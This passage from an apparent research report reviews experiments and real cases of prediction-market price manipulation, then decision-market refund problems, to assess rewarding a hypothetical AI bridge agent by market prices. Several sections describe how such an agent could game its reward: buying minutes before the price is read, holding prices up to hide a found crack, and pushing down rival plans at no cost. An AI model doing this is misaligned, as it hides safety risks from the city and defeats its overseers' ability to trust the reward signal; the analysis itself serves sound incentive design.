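Oprea, Porter and colleagues then added people who relied on the market. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* (2007), eight traders exchanged tickets that were worth either 0 or 100 points, with equal probability. Each trader received a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. A clue of this kind doubles the odds in favour of the value it points to, so if n of the eight clues point to 100, the odds that the ticket is worth 100 are

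4^(n − 4) to 1

Five such clues make the probability 80%, and six make it 94%. Five observers, who had no clues and could not trade, watched the market and predicted whether the ticket was worth 0 or 100. They earned 250 points if they were right and nothing otherwise.

In the manipulation sessions, four of the eight traders had a target, either 0 or 100, and earned up to 200 extra points depending on how many observers predicted it. The target was wrong half the time. The bonus was substantial, since a trader who kept the initial 200 points and two tickets would make 300 points on average. When the target was 100, the manipulators raised the average price by 7 points. When it was 0, they posted lower asks but did not move the price. Prices still reflected the clues, and Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers became less accurate.

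### Observers who see only the price

The observers had watched every bid, ask and trade as it happened. In *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, Tila and Porter tested how much watching the trading helped. They showed new observers a chart of the prices from the same sessions, with only the final bid and ask, and asked for the same predictions. They compared each prediction with the one someone who knew all eight clues would have made. The table shows how often the two agreed, according to their fitted model.

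| What observers saw | Manipulators | Five of eight clues agree | All eight clues agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live bids, asks and trades | No | 63% | 89% |
| Live bids, asks and trades | Yes | 59% | 82% |
| Chart of past prices | No | 60% | 83% |
| Chart of past prices | Yes | 51% | 55% |

The figures in the last row do not differ significantly from a coin toss. Groups of three who discussed the chart did no better than individuals when manipulators were present, and worse when manipulators were absent.

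By this measure, manipulators made live observers somewhat less accurate. The effect is statistically significant, so the original finding of no harm looks slightly too favourable. Accuracy fell much more among people who saw only the chart, probably because the manipulators affected bids and asks more than the prices of completed trades. Someone watching live could see the unusual offers and allow for them.

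This is discouraging for rewards based on a market price. If the city rewards the bridge agent according to the price at a certain time, it doesn't consider the bids and asks that led up to that price. A person or an AI system could study the full record before approving the reward, but the reward would then depend on that judgement as well as on the market.

### A manipulator with a third of the money

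Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to give manipulation the best chance of working. As before, eight traders had clues about an asset worth 0 or 100. Each started a round with 300 points. The manipulator had 1,200 points, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the asset's true value. The manipulator's pay depended on how much the observers invested in the wrong value, not on trading profits or losses. It was $6.25 a round if the observers put half their money there and $12.50 if they put all of it there.

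Only one manipulator was active at a time, so none could leave the manipulation to others. A manipulator was present in 16 of the 20 rounds. Traders and observers knew that one might be present, but not in which rounds.

Without manipulators, the average price in a round had a correlation of 0.69 with the correct estimate from all eight clues. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers gave ordinary traders the same total amount of money as in the manipulator session but included no manipulator, the correlation was 0.59, so the extra money does not explain the difference.

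The observers' investments also stopped following the clues. Ten of the 30 observers in the manipulation session were new to these markets, and their average investment had a correlation of −0.51 with the true value, so they tended to invest in the wrong direction. Of the other 20, ten had been observers in a session without manipulators and ten had been traders. Their investments had no significant correlation with the true value.

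In the last four rounds, two of the manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one kept it roughly level. This variation made the price harder to correct than a steady bias would have. The ten former observers tended to invest against price movements, while the ten former traders followed those movements, and neither approach helped.

The bids and asks still carried some information about the asset's value. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of bids and asks. When a manipulator was present, asks outnumbered bids by an average of 4.0 if the asset was worth nothing and by 1.9 if it was worth 100. Because there were more asks than bids in both cases, an observer would have needed to know the normal difference to interpret the one they saw. The observers who earned the most watched this balance, while those who earned the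 least followed the price. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit observers who trust the bids and asks. If the city used bids and asks to calculate the bridge agent's reward, the agent would have a reason to learn how to manipulate them.

Manipulation also cost less than one might expect. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, and the ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting money. The earlier estimate that a push from 93 to 95 cents would cost the bridge agent $38 assumed that the initial market price was correct. These manipulators knew more than the other traders, which may be why they could afford to mislead them. An agent that had inspected the bridges might have the same advantage.

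The experiment is better evidence that such a failure can happen than of how often it does. Each treatment had only one session, with eight ordinary traders and four people taking turns as the manipulator. Prices were also a poor guide to the asset's value even without manipulators, averaging 61 when it was worth nothing and 71 when it was worth 100. With manipulators, the averages were 55 and 59.

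### A reward for the closing price

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, paid manipulators for the price itself instead of for what observers believed. Twelve people traded a share worth 20, 40 or 80 points, with clues like those in the 2006 experiment. In half of the rounds, one randomly chosen trader became the manipulator and received

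250 + 15 × (closing price − median price)

The closing price was the price of the last trade in the 200-second round. Each additional point in the closing price was worth 15 points to the manipulator, who earned nothing from the cash or shares left at the end. The other traders knew this formula, so they knew any manipulator would want a high closing price, but they did not know whether a given round had a manipulator.

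Manipulators tended to sell shares in the middle of the round to raise cash, then buy heavily in the last ten seconds. They submitted about twelve times as many aggressive buy orders (ones large enough to use up the cheapest asks and continue to more expensive ones) as ordinary traders did. Compared with sessions in which manipulation was impossible, the price was about 5 points further from the true value throughout the round and 10 points further in the last ten seconds, which is half the value of a share worth 20 points.

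The 2006 manipulators failed even though there were six of them. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš attribute the difference in results mainly to the 2006 manipulators having to raise the median price rather than the last price. A trader can raise the last price with a burst of buying at the end of the round, when others have little time to respond, but raising the median requires keeping the price high for much of the round.

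After each round, the ordinary traders guessed whether there had been a manipulator, gaining 50 points if they were right and losing 50 if they were wrong. When there was a manipulator, they were right 49% of the time. There was some sign that they offered more shares for sale in the last ten seconds, as one would expect if they hoped to profit from a manipulator's purchases, but they did not offer enough to keep the price down.

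The possibility of manipulation did not make prices significantly less accurate in rounds without a manipulator. But it made trading more expensive, because traders were less sure what the share was worth and left a wider gap between their bids and asks. The number of trades also fell. That could make a thin market easier to manipulate, since there would be fewer offers for a manipulator to buy up.

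In another treatment, potential manipulators could choose not to trade. If they did trade, and at least eight of the other eleven traders guessed that they had, they lost the amount they would otherwise have gained from manipulation. They chose not to trade in 22% of cases. When they did trade, they bought less aggressively, and prices were not significantly less accurate than in the sessions without manipulation, but the gap between bids and asks remained wide. Manipulation was still slightly profitable, as those who traded earned 296 points on average and those who didn't earned 250.

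Ignoring a manipulator's trading losses can be realistic, because these losses can be tiny compared with the outside gain. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe how, on the last trading day of February 1999, fund managers at the Canadian firm RT Capital pushed up the closing price of a company whose shares they held. They lost roughly $1,200 on the purchases, which raised the reported value of their holding by $3.2 million.

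### Purchases that other traders mistake for information

In *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, Veiga and Vorsatz (2008) studied when traders mistake a manipulator's purchases for inside knowledge. They used a computer program instead of a paid manipulator. The program had no information about the asset's value. In every round it bought ten shares soon after the market opened and later sold them, along with four it had started with. The human traders knew that an uninformed program was taking part, but not what it would do.

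The researchers ran 36 sessions with twelve students in each. The asset was worth 125, 375 or 525 points. In some sessions, four of the twelve traders knew the exact value and the rest knew nothing. In others, either six or all twelve had partial clues. The program raised the average price only when the asset was worth 125 points and four traders knew it. The average was 303 points in that case, compared with 234 without the program. By the end of the round, the difference had shrunk to 24 points and was no longer statistically significant.

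This pattern makes sense if the other traders were looking for insiders to imitate. An early purchase could look like an insider's when they knew that some people had perfect information, but they had less reason to copy it when everyone had partial clues at best.

In Veiga and Vorsatz's earlier experiment, *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market*, a similar program did raise the last price when the asset had a low value. Only three of the twelve traders knew the value, and there were half as many shares, so buying ten of them absorbed a much larger part of the supply. The program's influence lasted longer in this smaller market with fewer informed traders. A market on one city's bridges would probably also be small and have few informed traders.

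In the later experiment, the program also made money, earning between 1,391 and 1,502 points a round, depending on who had information, while a trader who did nothing would have earned 1,367. But the program always sold what it had bought, which pushed the price back down before the round ended. The bridge agent would have no reason to sell before the city read the price.

Traders may also mislead one another without any outside incentive, to profit from later trades. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for this in markets that used a scoring rule like the logarithmic one. Theory predicts more bluffing and more delay when traders hold complementary information, meaning information that is worth more together than separately. When traders had to act in a fixed order, Jian and Sami found that complementary information led to more delay but no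 more bluffing. When traders could act whenever they liked, neither prediction held. The market was also more accurate when the order was fixed. These traders could gain only from the market, so the study is only weak evidence about an agent rewarded on the price, but it suggests that people do not use every manipulative strategy that theory allows.

### When decision-makers distrust an accurate price

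Manipulation can also do harm because people who suspect it may disregard an accurate price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan measured this by asking a committee of four managers to choose a policy after watching a market's prices.

Each of three possible states of the world had a contract that paid 10 points if that state was the true one. Eight traders had clues that together revealed the true state. Each state also had a matching policy. The managers earned 400 points if the committee chose the policy for the true state and lost 400 if it chose either of the others. They could also keep the status quo for a guaranteed 100 points. They saw the prices of completed trades but not the bids and asks.

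In about half of the rounds, two of the eight traders became manipulators. They earned 1,000 points if the committee chose one particular wrong policy and lost 400 if it chose either of the other two. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether there were manipulators in the round. In the rest, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

| Manipulators | Did everyone know? | Highest price was on the true state | Votes that followed the highest price | Committees that chose the right policy |
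|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Yes | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| Absent | No | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Present | Yes | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Present | No | 68% | 58% | 43% |

In the first two rows, prices pointed to the true state about equally often, but managers who were unsure whether prices were being manipulated followed them less and voted for the status quo more often. Correct decisions fell from 93% to 76%, a difference just short of statistical significance, while the increase in votes for the status quo is significant. Based on their votes, the unsure managers would have earned an average of 237 points in these rounds, compared with 374 if they had always followed the highest price.

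They were too cautious, even given what they knew. They couldn't tell that the manipulators were absent from those rounds, but always following the highest price would have earned 242 points across all the rounds in their sessions, with and without manipulators, well above the safe 100.

When manipulators were present, many managers voted for a policy other than the one with the highest price. They did this in 30% of votes when everyone knew about the manipulators, and in 21% when participants did not know. As a result, the managers' votes were worth less on average than the status quo. The manipulators had made the market less informative, but following the price would still have been worth more on average than the status quo. In five of the fourteen sessions, however, managers would have done better in manipulated rounds to keep the status quo than to follow the price.

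People may trust markets less than other sources that are easier to manipulate. Choo and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu, who compared markets with group discussions when some participants had an incentive to manipulate. The markets performed better, but both the participants and outside observers said they trusted the groups more.

If the city mistrusted the price, it would discount every rise, including those that come from real repairs. That would weaken the bridge agent's incentive to do honest work, as mistrust did in the signal-jamming model.

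### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the experiments in which a person earned money by manipulating.

| Experiment | Manipulators | What earned the bonus | Did trading losses reduce their pay? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | 6 of 12 traders | High median price | Yes | Price no less accurate |
| Oprea and colleagues | 4 of 8 traders | Observers predicting a target | Yes | Small effect on prices and on live observers |
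| Choo and colleagues | 2 of 8 traders | Managers choosing a particular wrong policy | Yes | Highest price wrong in 25–32% of markets, up from 5–7% |
| Deck and colleagues | 1, with a third of the money | Observers investing wrongly | No | Price uninformative |
| Comerton-Forde and Putniņš | 1 of 12 traders | Closing price above the median | No | Error 10 points larger at the close |

The size of the bonus compared with what the manipulator could lose fits the results better than the number of manipulators, which doesn't explain why one did more damage than six. In Oprea and colleagues' experiment, the bonus was at most two-thirds of the average value of a trader's initial holdings. In Choo and colleagues' experiment, a manipulator who turned the committee from the right policy to the wrong one the manipulator favoured gained 1,400 points, more than five times the value of the initial holdings.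 The manipulators in the last two rows couldn't lose anything by trading. This pattern agrees with the calculation for the automated market maker, in which the manipulator's best push grows with the reward for a higher price. But nobody has varied the bonus while keeping everything else the same, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Knowing that manipulators are present seems to help only a little. In Choo and colleagues' direct test, the highest price was right in 75% of markets when everyone knew about the manipulators, instead of 68%. Knowing which way a manipulator wants to push the price isn't enough either. Traders in Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's experiment knew this, but because only some rounds had a manipulator, they couldn't tell a manipulator's purchases from an informed trader's.

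These markets also left out one of the main defences against manipulation. Hanson and Oprea argue that manipulators make it more profitable for other traders to become informed, but the researchers fixed what each trader knew, and nobody could pay to learn more. Traders outside the laboratory have more time to investigate, at least if the facts are available to them.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's experiment is the closest match to an AI agent rewarded on the price. Their manipulators, like the bridge agent, gained from a higher price at a known moment, whatever happened to the asset afterwards. The match is closest if the agent trades with the city's money and its losses don't reduce its reward. Like Deck and colleagues' manipulators, the agent would also know more than the people it trades against. It would have thousands of training trials to improve its timing, whereas each of these students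 took part in only 16 rounds and was the manipulator in few of them.

The city could better match the 2006 experiment by deducting the agent's trading losses from its reward and basing that reward on the median price over a long period. This would make manipulation more expensive, but the 2006 result might still not apply, because each manipulator in that experiment could hope that the other five would take the losses needed to move the price. A single agent would know that it had to take those losses itself.

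## Does price manipulation last in real prediction markets?

Manipulation can distort the price in a small prediction market for at least two months. In busier markets, prices have usually recovered within a day, and sometimes within minutes. The best evidence comes from researchers who made random trades in real markets, because such trades carry no information about the event. Studies of suspected manipulators cover larger markets and larger sums, but they can't show what the price would have been without the suspect's trades. An agent rewarded on the price at a known time may need to distort it for only a few minutes.

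### Random bets on horses and a presidential election

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. Racetrack odds depend on how much money is bet on each horse, so his bets visibly moved the odds compared with those on similar horses. Once he cancelled a bet, the odds could stay distorted only if other people had followed it. Some bettors apparently took the bets as a sign of inside knowledge and others did not, and the net effect of their reactions was close to zero.

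The racetrack evidence is weak evidence about an agent that buys contracts and keeps them. Bettors place most of their money just before a race starts, and those with inside information have good reason to wait until then, so others have little reason to be swayed by an early bet.

In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) made trades during the 2000 presidential election and left them in place. They used the Iowa Electronic Market, a real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, where about 1,000 people were trading with at most $500 each. One contract paid out on which candidate got the most votes, and another on each candidate's share of the vote. Rhode and Strumpf made 11 rounds of trades worth $3,116, about 2% of all the trading, and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back. They traded late in the evening, when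 few people were watching and a distortion was most likely to last.

Half an hour after a round of trades, the price of the winner contract had moved by an average of 2.5 cents. Across all 11 rounds, half of this effect disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. The effect lasted about a day when the manipulators traded both contracts at once, as someone with inside information might. When they traded only one contract, the price of the other hardly moved, which suggests that other traders did not take the trades as news about the candidates.

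With only 11 rounds, campaign news could easily have hidden a small effect that lasted for weeks. A much larger experiment found one.

### A 5-point push in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made trades on Manifold, a platform where users create their own markets. Traders used a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Prices on Manifold were still well calibrated, and many of the trades came from automated programs looking for mispriced contracts. The average market in the experiment had 27 traders.

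The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They made one trade in each market in the first two groups, buying enough contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and lower it by 5 points in the second. They left the third group alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and checked them again after 60 days. The trades opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups, which would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

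| Time since the trade | Gap in average price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 |

Prices recovered fastest in the first week and more slowly after that. By day 60, the answers to 46 of the questions were known, so a trade made two months earlier could hardly affect those prices. In the other markets, the gap was still 5.9 points.

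The bridge agent would only push the price up. In the experiment, upward pushes still had an effect of a little over 4 points after a week, and downward pushes had an effect of about 3, although this difference could be due to chance. If the bridge market behaved like the average market in the experiment, a push from 93 to 95 cents would leave the price at about 94.5 cents a week later.

Some kinds of market recovered faster. The table compares the gaps after one week.

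| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| At least the median number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| At least the median number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also couldn't assign these features at random, so something else about the busier markets may explain why they recovered faster. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, the gap was still 6.3 points after a week.

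### Why other traders correct only part of a push

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the result with a model in which traders disagree about the probability of an event, dislike risk and have limited money. When a manipulator raises the price, the other traders sell some of their contracts or bet against the event, which pushes the price back down. But traders who dislike risk correct only part of a mispricing, as Bayesian Investor pointed out, so the price doesn't fully return to its earlier level.

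In the basic simulation, 11 traders have 100 units of money each, and their beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under the model's pricing rule, raising the price from 50 to 55 costs the manipulator about 106 units, slightly more than any other trader has. The other traders eventually reverse 40% of the increase, leaving the price at about 53.

They correct even less if they learn from the price. Suppose a trader's original belief is π and the market price is p. The trader's new belief is

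π′ = λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ is the weight the trader gives to the price. If λ is 0.4, someone who thought the chance was 50% will raise this estimate to 52% when the price reaches 55, and will see less reason to bet against it.

| Version of the simulation | Share of the push eventually undone |
|---|---|
| 11 traders who ignore the price (λ = 0) | 40% |
| λ = 0.4 | 33% |
| λ = 0.8 | 16% |
| λ = 1 | 0% |
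| 61 traders who ignore the price | 82% |
| 11 traders who all start with a belief of 50% | 52% |

The model is consistent with prices recovering faster on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, because traders could consult another forecast. It may also explain why the earlier experiments found so little lasting effect. The Iowa market had many more traders than a typical Manifold market, and they could check its prices against opinion polls. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that regular bettors at a racetrack may broadly agree on what a horse's odds should be.

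A market on one city's bridges would probably have few traders and no outside forecast. Traders might also mistake the agent's purchases for inside knowledge. Publishing the agent's reward could make them more sceptical. Rasooly and Rozzi gave traders no such warning, so their experiment can't show how much it would help.

### Repeating the experiment with real money

Traders might correct prices more thoroughly for cash than for charitable donations. This became testable in late 2024, when Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars almost one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi moved the price by 4 points in 110 of these markets, up in some and down in others, spending an average of $15.72 per trade. The 8-point gap between the two groups shrank to 5.9 points after one day and 4.6 after six.

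That is a 42% reduction in six days, compared with 25% in a week in the main experiment. But the sample was small, and the true gap after six days could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.8 to 7.5 points. The cash markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, the gap shrank by 43% in the cash markets and 51% in the charity ones, so real money made no clear difference.

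Both experiments used markets whose prices were cheap to move. The main one excluded markets where a 5-point push would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency, worth $2 in donations. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of the same size would last longer in a market with more money, because it would cost more to reverse and look more like an informed trader's work. They also think a determined manipulator could do better by trading repeatedly and in varying amounts. They can't test either idea with their data, so the evidence on large markets comes mainly from cases of suspected manipulation.

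### Suspected manipulation of American election markets

Political parties had a motive to manipulate election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944. Party officials bet openly, and total betting in 1916 reached $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers and found 19 accusations that someone was betting to move the odds. In presidential races, the price moved about 3.5 points in the alleged manipulator's favour on the day and was back in its earlier range two days later. When they included state and city races, prices were still above their earlier range five days after alleged manipulation by Democrats. They take this as a sign that the effects of manipulation lasted longer in local markets.

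Prices recovered much faster on Tradesports in 2004. Five minutes after the sudden attack on George W. Bush's contract began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. An attack a month earlier lowered the price by 13 points over 14 minutes, and the effect lasted for about 45 minutes after the attack ended. This fits Bayesian Investor's view that patient manipulation works better, though two attacks are limited evidence.

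The trader who bet on Mitt Romney in 2012 kept a price distorted for longer. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every trade in the Intrade exchange's presidential market. The trader provided a third of the money bet on Romney in the two weeks before the election, and eventually lost almost $7 million.

On Election Day the trader used large standing orders to keep the price from moving, offering to buy tens of thousands of Romney contracts at about 30% of their face value and to sell Barack Obama's at about 70%. Anyone who wanted to raise Obama's price had to buy every contract offered at that price first. At 7:30 that evening that would have cost more than $100,000, and traders couldn't transfer new money to the exchange in time. Over the next 90 minutes, the trader spent more than $375,000 to hold the prices in place. When the trader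 withdrew at 9 pm, Obama's price quickly rose to its level on Betfair, a larger exchange where it had been free to move all day.

An agent could use the same method to hide bad news. Suppose an inspector finds a crack and other traders begin to sell the bridge contract. The agent could offer 93 cents for every contract they want to sell, and the price would stay at 93 cents until the agent ran out of money.

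Rothschild and Sethi think the Romney trader was probably trying to influence beliefs about the race, but they can't rule out other motives. Someone who simply expected Romney to win could have bought the same bet more cheaply on Betfair, although this was harder for Americans. The trades could also have insured investments that would lose value if Romney won, but share prices in 2012 did not react to the candidates' prospects as this explanation would require.

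### Israel's 2026 election

In October 2026 the law professors Moran Ofir and Joshua Mitts, with Dan Zimmerman of the company BETINT, published a study of 1.24 million trades in Polymarket's Israeli election markets. According to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, two accounts spent $3,200 in late August, the most they could lose, on contracts that would pay out if Ofer Winter, who had founded a party two days earlier, became prime minister. The price rose from 0.7 to 6.65 cents. The Times of Israel's *As polls show deadlock, betting markets strongly favor Eisenkot to replace Netanyahu* reports that within hours a major newspaper announced that Winter had overtaken the established politician Avigdor Lieberman.

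On 29 September another account bought $155,000 of contracts on the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in two purchases 23 minutes apart. The price rose from 29.5 to 36 cents, but the effect was gone within two hours. The news site Davar reports that the buyer paid about $28,000 above the earlier market price on a purchase of $100,000, which works out at an average of 41 cents per contract. Someone who only wanted to bet on Netanyahu could have saved money by buying more slowly, so Ofir considers the trades a deliberate attempt to move the price.

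People had traded about $54 million on the next prime minister by the day before the election, according to the news site Ynet. But that total covers several candidates and many months of trading, while the cost of moving a price depends on how many contracts other people are offering at that moment. Ofir told Globes that most of the suspicious trades took place in the middle of the night or on the eve of a holiday, when few people were trading. She also described accounts that traded back and forth with each other, which made the market look busier than it was. The city therefore couldn't rely on total trading volume to judge how hard its market would be to manipulate.

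The researchers warn that their findings don't prove every unusual price movement was deliberate manipulation. They also interpret one account's large bets on Netanyahu as possible evidence of inside information. A trader with inside information might well overpay to buy quickly.

Ynet reported that Netanyahu's price jumped to 48 cents after the exit polls on 27 October, while The Straits Times' *Polymarket investigates suspicious trades on Israel election* put it at 59. At either price, anyone who had bought at 41 cents and held on would have been in profit. That doesn't show that the buyer knew anything in September, but it makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the buyer was making a genuine bet.

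### What trading records can't show

To measure the effect of a suspicious purchase, one would need to know what the price would have been without it. The record contains only the total change:

change in price = effect of the purchase + effect of everything else

"Everything else" includes news, other people's trades and any genuine information that led the buyer to act. In a randomised experiment, these influences are the same on average in the markets pushed up and the markets pushed down, so the gap between the two groups measures the effect of the trades. With a single suspicious purchase, nobody can separate the effect of the trade from everything else.

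The record can be misleading. On 12 July, a $152 purchase in the Israeli market put Netanyahu's main rival, Gadi Eisenkot, in the lead because their prices were almost equal. Eisenkot stayed ahead until the election three months later, but it is hard to believe that the purchase kept him there.

Manipulation is probably more successful than it looks, because failed attempts tend to be easier to spot. When a price jumps and soon falls back without any news, observers can reasonably suspect a failed manipulation. If the manipulator convinces other traders and the price stays up, the purchase looks like a well-informed trade.

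Another market's price can roughly substitute for the missing price, as Betfair's did in 2012. The comparison is less reliable if traders respond to manipulation in one market by trading in the other, because both prices will then move.

The outcome of the event also doesn't reveal whether an earlier price was distorted. In October 2024, Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 66.7% chance of winning the presidency, while most election models had the race close to even. Lehman (2024) reports in *Is Election Betting Bad for Democracy?* that four accounts had driven the price up, and that Polymarket traced them all to one French trader. Trump won, but he could easily have won whether his true chance was 50% or 67%.

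### When a few minutes are enough

If the city pays the agent according to the price at noon on a known date, the agent only needs the price to be high at noon. It can buy a few minutes earlier, as the laboratory manipulators did when their pay depended on the closing price. Every manipulated price change described here would have lasted long enough for this to work, including the attack on Tradesports that was over in five minutes.

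In September 2024, Polymarket accidentally created a similar incentive by running a side market on which presidential candidate would be ahead in its main election market on 6 September. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports that users accused wealthy traders of placing large orders in the main market to win a $4 million pot in the side market. Those traders could win the side bet without being right about the election. Sethi (2024), in *A failed attempt at market manipulation*, judged the attempt unsuccessful, though an AI agent in training could keep trying.

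*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over five minutes. It found signs that traders bought or sold Bitcoin itself in the last ten seconds, which changed the outcome instead of the forecast. The signs largely disappeared after August 2026, when Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price instead of the price at a single instant.

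How long a distortion lasts matters more if the agent doesn't know when the city will read the price, or if the reward depends on the average price over time. A two-hour jump of 6.5 points, like the one in Netanyahu's price, would add only about 0.02 points to a 30-day average. A 5-point push that faded as slowly as those on Manifold would add more than 3 points.

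## What changes when bets on rejected actions are refunded?

Refunds can make manipulation free. In a decision market, the city opens one market for each plan and adopts the plan with the highest price. It never learns how the rejected plans would have turned out, so it cancels those markets and returns the traders' money. A trader who pushes down the price of a rival plan until the city rejects it loses nothing. The main theoretical remedy requires the city to occasionally adopt a plan it believes is worse. Manipulation has done less damage in experiments and in attacks on working decision markets than the theory might suggest, but conditions in most of these cases were unfavourable to the manipulator.

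### Pushing down the rival plan

Suppose the city's engineers propose plan A, which has a 60% chance of getting every bridge through the ten years, and the agent proposes plan B, which has a 50% chance. Both plans' market prices start out correct. The agent receives its forecast-based reward only if the city adopts plan B, so it bets against plan A until plan A's price falls to 40 cents. The city adopts plan B and refunds all bets on plan A.

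If the city settled those bets instead of refunding them, pushing a price from a correct 60 cents down to 40 would cost the agent $811 on average under the logarithmic market maker with b = $10,000. With refunds, the agent still has to deposit $4,055, but it gets the money back when the city announces its decision, rather than ten years later, and can use it to manipulate the next decision.

The agent could instead raise the price of plan B from 50 to 61 cents. The city would again adopt plan B but would settle these bets, and the agent would lose $248 on average. The table shows who bears the cost in each case.

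| What the agent did | City adopts plan A | City adopts plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against plan A to lower its price | Agent bears the loss | City refunds the agent |
| Bet on plan B to raise its price | City refunds the agent | Agent bears the loss |

An agent whose reward also rises with the price of plan B has a reason to eliminate plan A, which costs it nothing, and then push up the price of plan B as far as the reward justifies.

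A record of outcomes would not expose the false forecast about plan A, because plan A is never carried out. If the price of plan B stays at 50 cents and half of such plans succeed, the city's forecasts will look perfectly calibrated.

Refunds also weaken the incentive to correct the price. A trader who raises plan A's price from 40 to 49 cents has bought contracts for less than they are worth, but plan B's price is still higher, so the trader gets a refund and no profit. A trader who raises it to 60 cents can expect to gain $811, because the city will then adopt plan A and settle the bets. Raising the price past 50 cents takes a deposit of about $1,800, so a trader with $1,000 will profit only if others join in. The agent bears its full loss if they do, but they have no chance to join in if the agent trades last.

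### Traders who don't care which action wins

A trader can gain from misleading the decision-maker even without an outside incentive. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives the weaker developer a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and the stronger one 80%. An expert agrees about the stronger developer but thinks the weaker one's chance is 70%. If the expert only corrects the weaker developer's price, the manager still hires the stronger developer and refunds the expert's bets on the weaker one. But if the expert also pushes the stronger developer's price below 70 cents, the manager hires the weaker one, and the expert can expect a profit on the contracts bought at around 60 cents.

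Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010. They studied a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast, a policy they called the max rule. They proved that under this policy, no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that a single forecaster reports honestly. A symmetric scoring rule rewards only accuracy, whether or not the outcome is good.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats their example. One action has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. An honest forecaster has an expected score of

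ln 0.5 = −0.69

If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and the expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The forecaster does better because the result of the worse action is easier to predict. (Hudson's own remedy for this incentive is to score competing forecasters against each other.)

With a single forecaster, an asymmetric rule can solve part of the problem. It pays more when the chosen action turns out well, so the forecaster gains by revealing the best action. This doesn't extend to a market with several traders. According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm showed that under the max rule no scoring rule gives every trader a reason to be honest, even if each one considers only their current trade. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes real-world decision-making by such markets as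 a hard problem in general.

### Sometimes choosing at random

Chen and colleagues found a way round this result by giving up the max rule. The city gives every plan some chance of being chosen, announces how those chances will depend on the final prices, and then draws the plan at random. If the plan it draws had a chance d, it multiplies all gains and losses in that plan's market by 1/d. A trader's expected payment from each market is then

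d × (1/d) × ordinary payment = ordinary payment

This is what the trader would expect if the city settled every market, so the trader no longer gains any advantage in the markets themselves by steering the decision.

Suppose the city adopts the plan with the higher price 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. After the agent pushes plan A down to 40 cents, the city has only a 10% chance of settling the bets on plan A, but the loss will be ten times as large if it does. The expected loss is again $811.

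Chen and colleagues also prove that some randomness is unavoidable. If the city never adopts a certain plan, a trader's opinion of that plan can't affect the trader's pay, so no payment rule can make honesty about it strictly better than lying.

The most obvious drawback is that the city will sometimes adopt a plan it believes is worse. In the example, this lowers the average chance of success only from 60% to 59%. If plan B had a 10% chance of success, the average would fall to 55%.

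The city can reduce this cost by choosing at random less often, but the payouts then grow. In a market that opens at 50 cents, the most the city can lose rises from about $6,900 to $69,000 if a plan has a 10% chance of adoption, and to $690,000 if it has a 1% chance. Traders also need larger deposits. Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest chance a decision-maker can afford to give each action by dividing the most it could owe in that action's market by its budget. If the city could owe up to $6,900 in each market and had $100,000 to spend, each plan would need at least a 6.9% chance. The chances for 15 plans would add up to more than 100%, and an agent in training may propose thousands.

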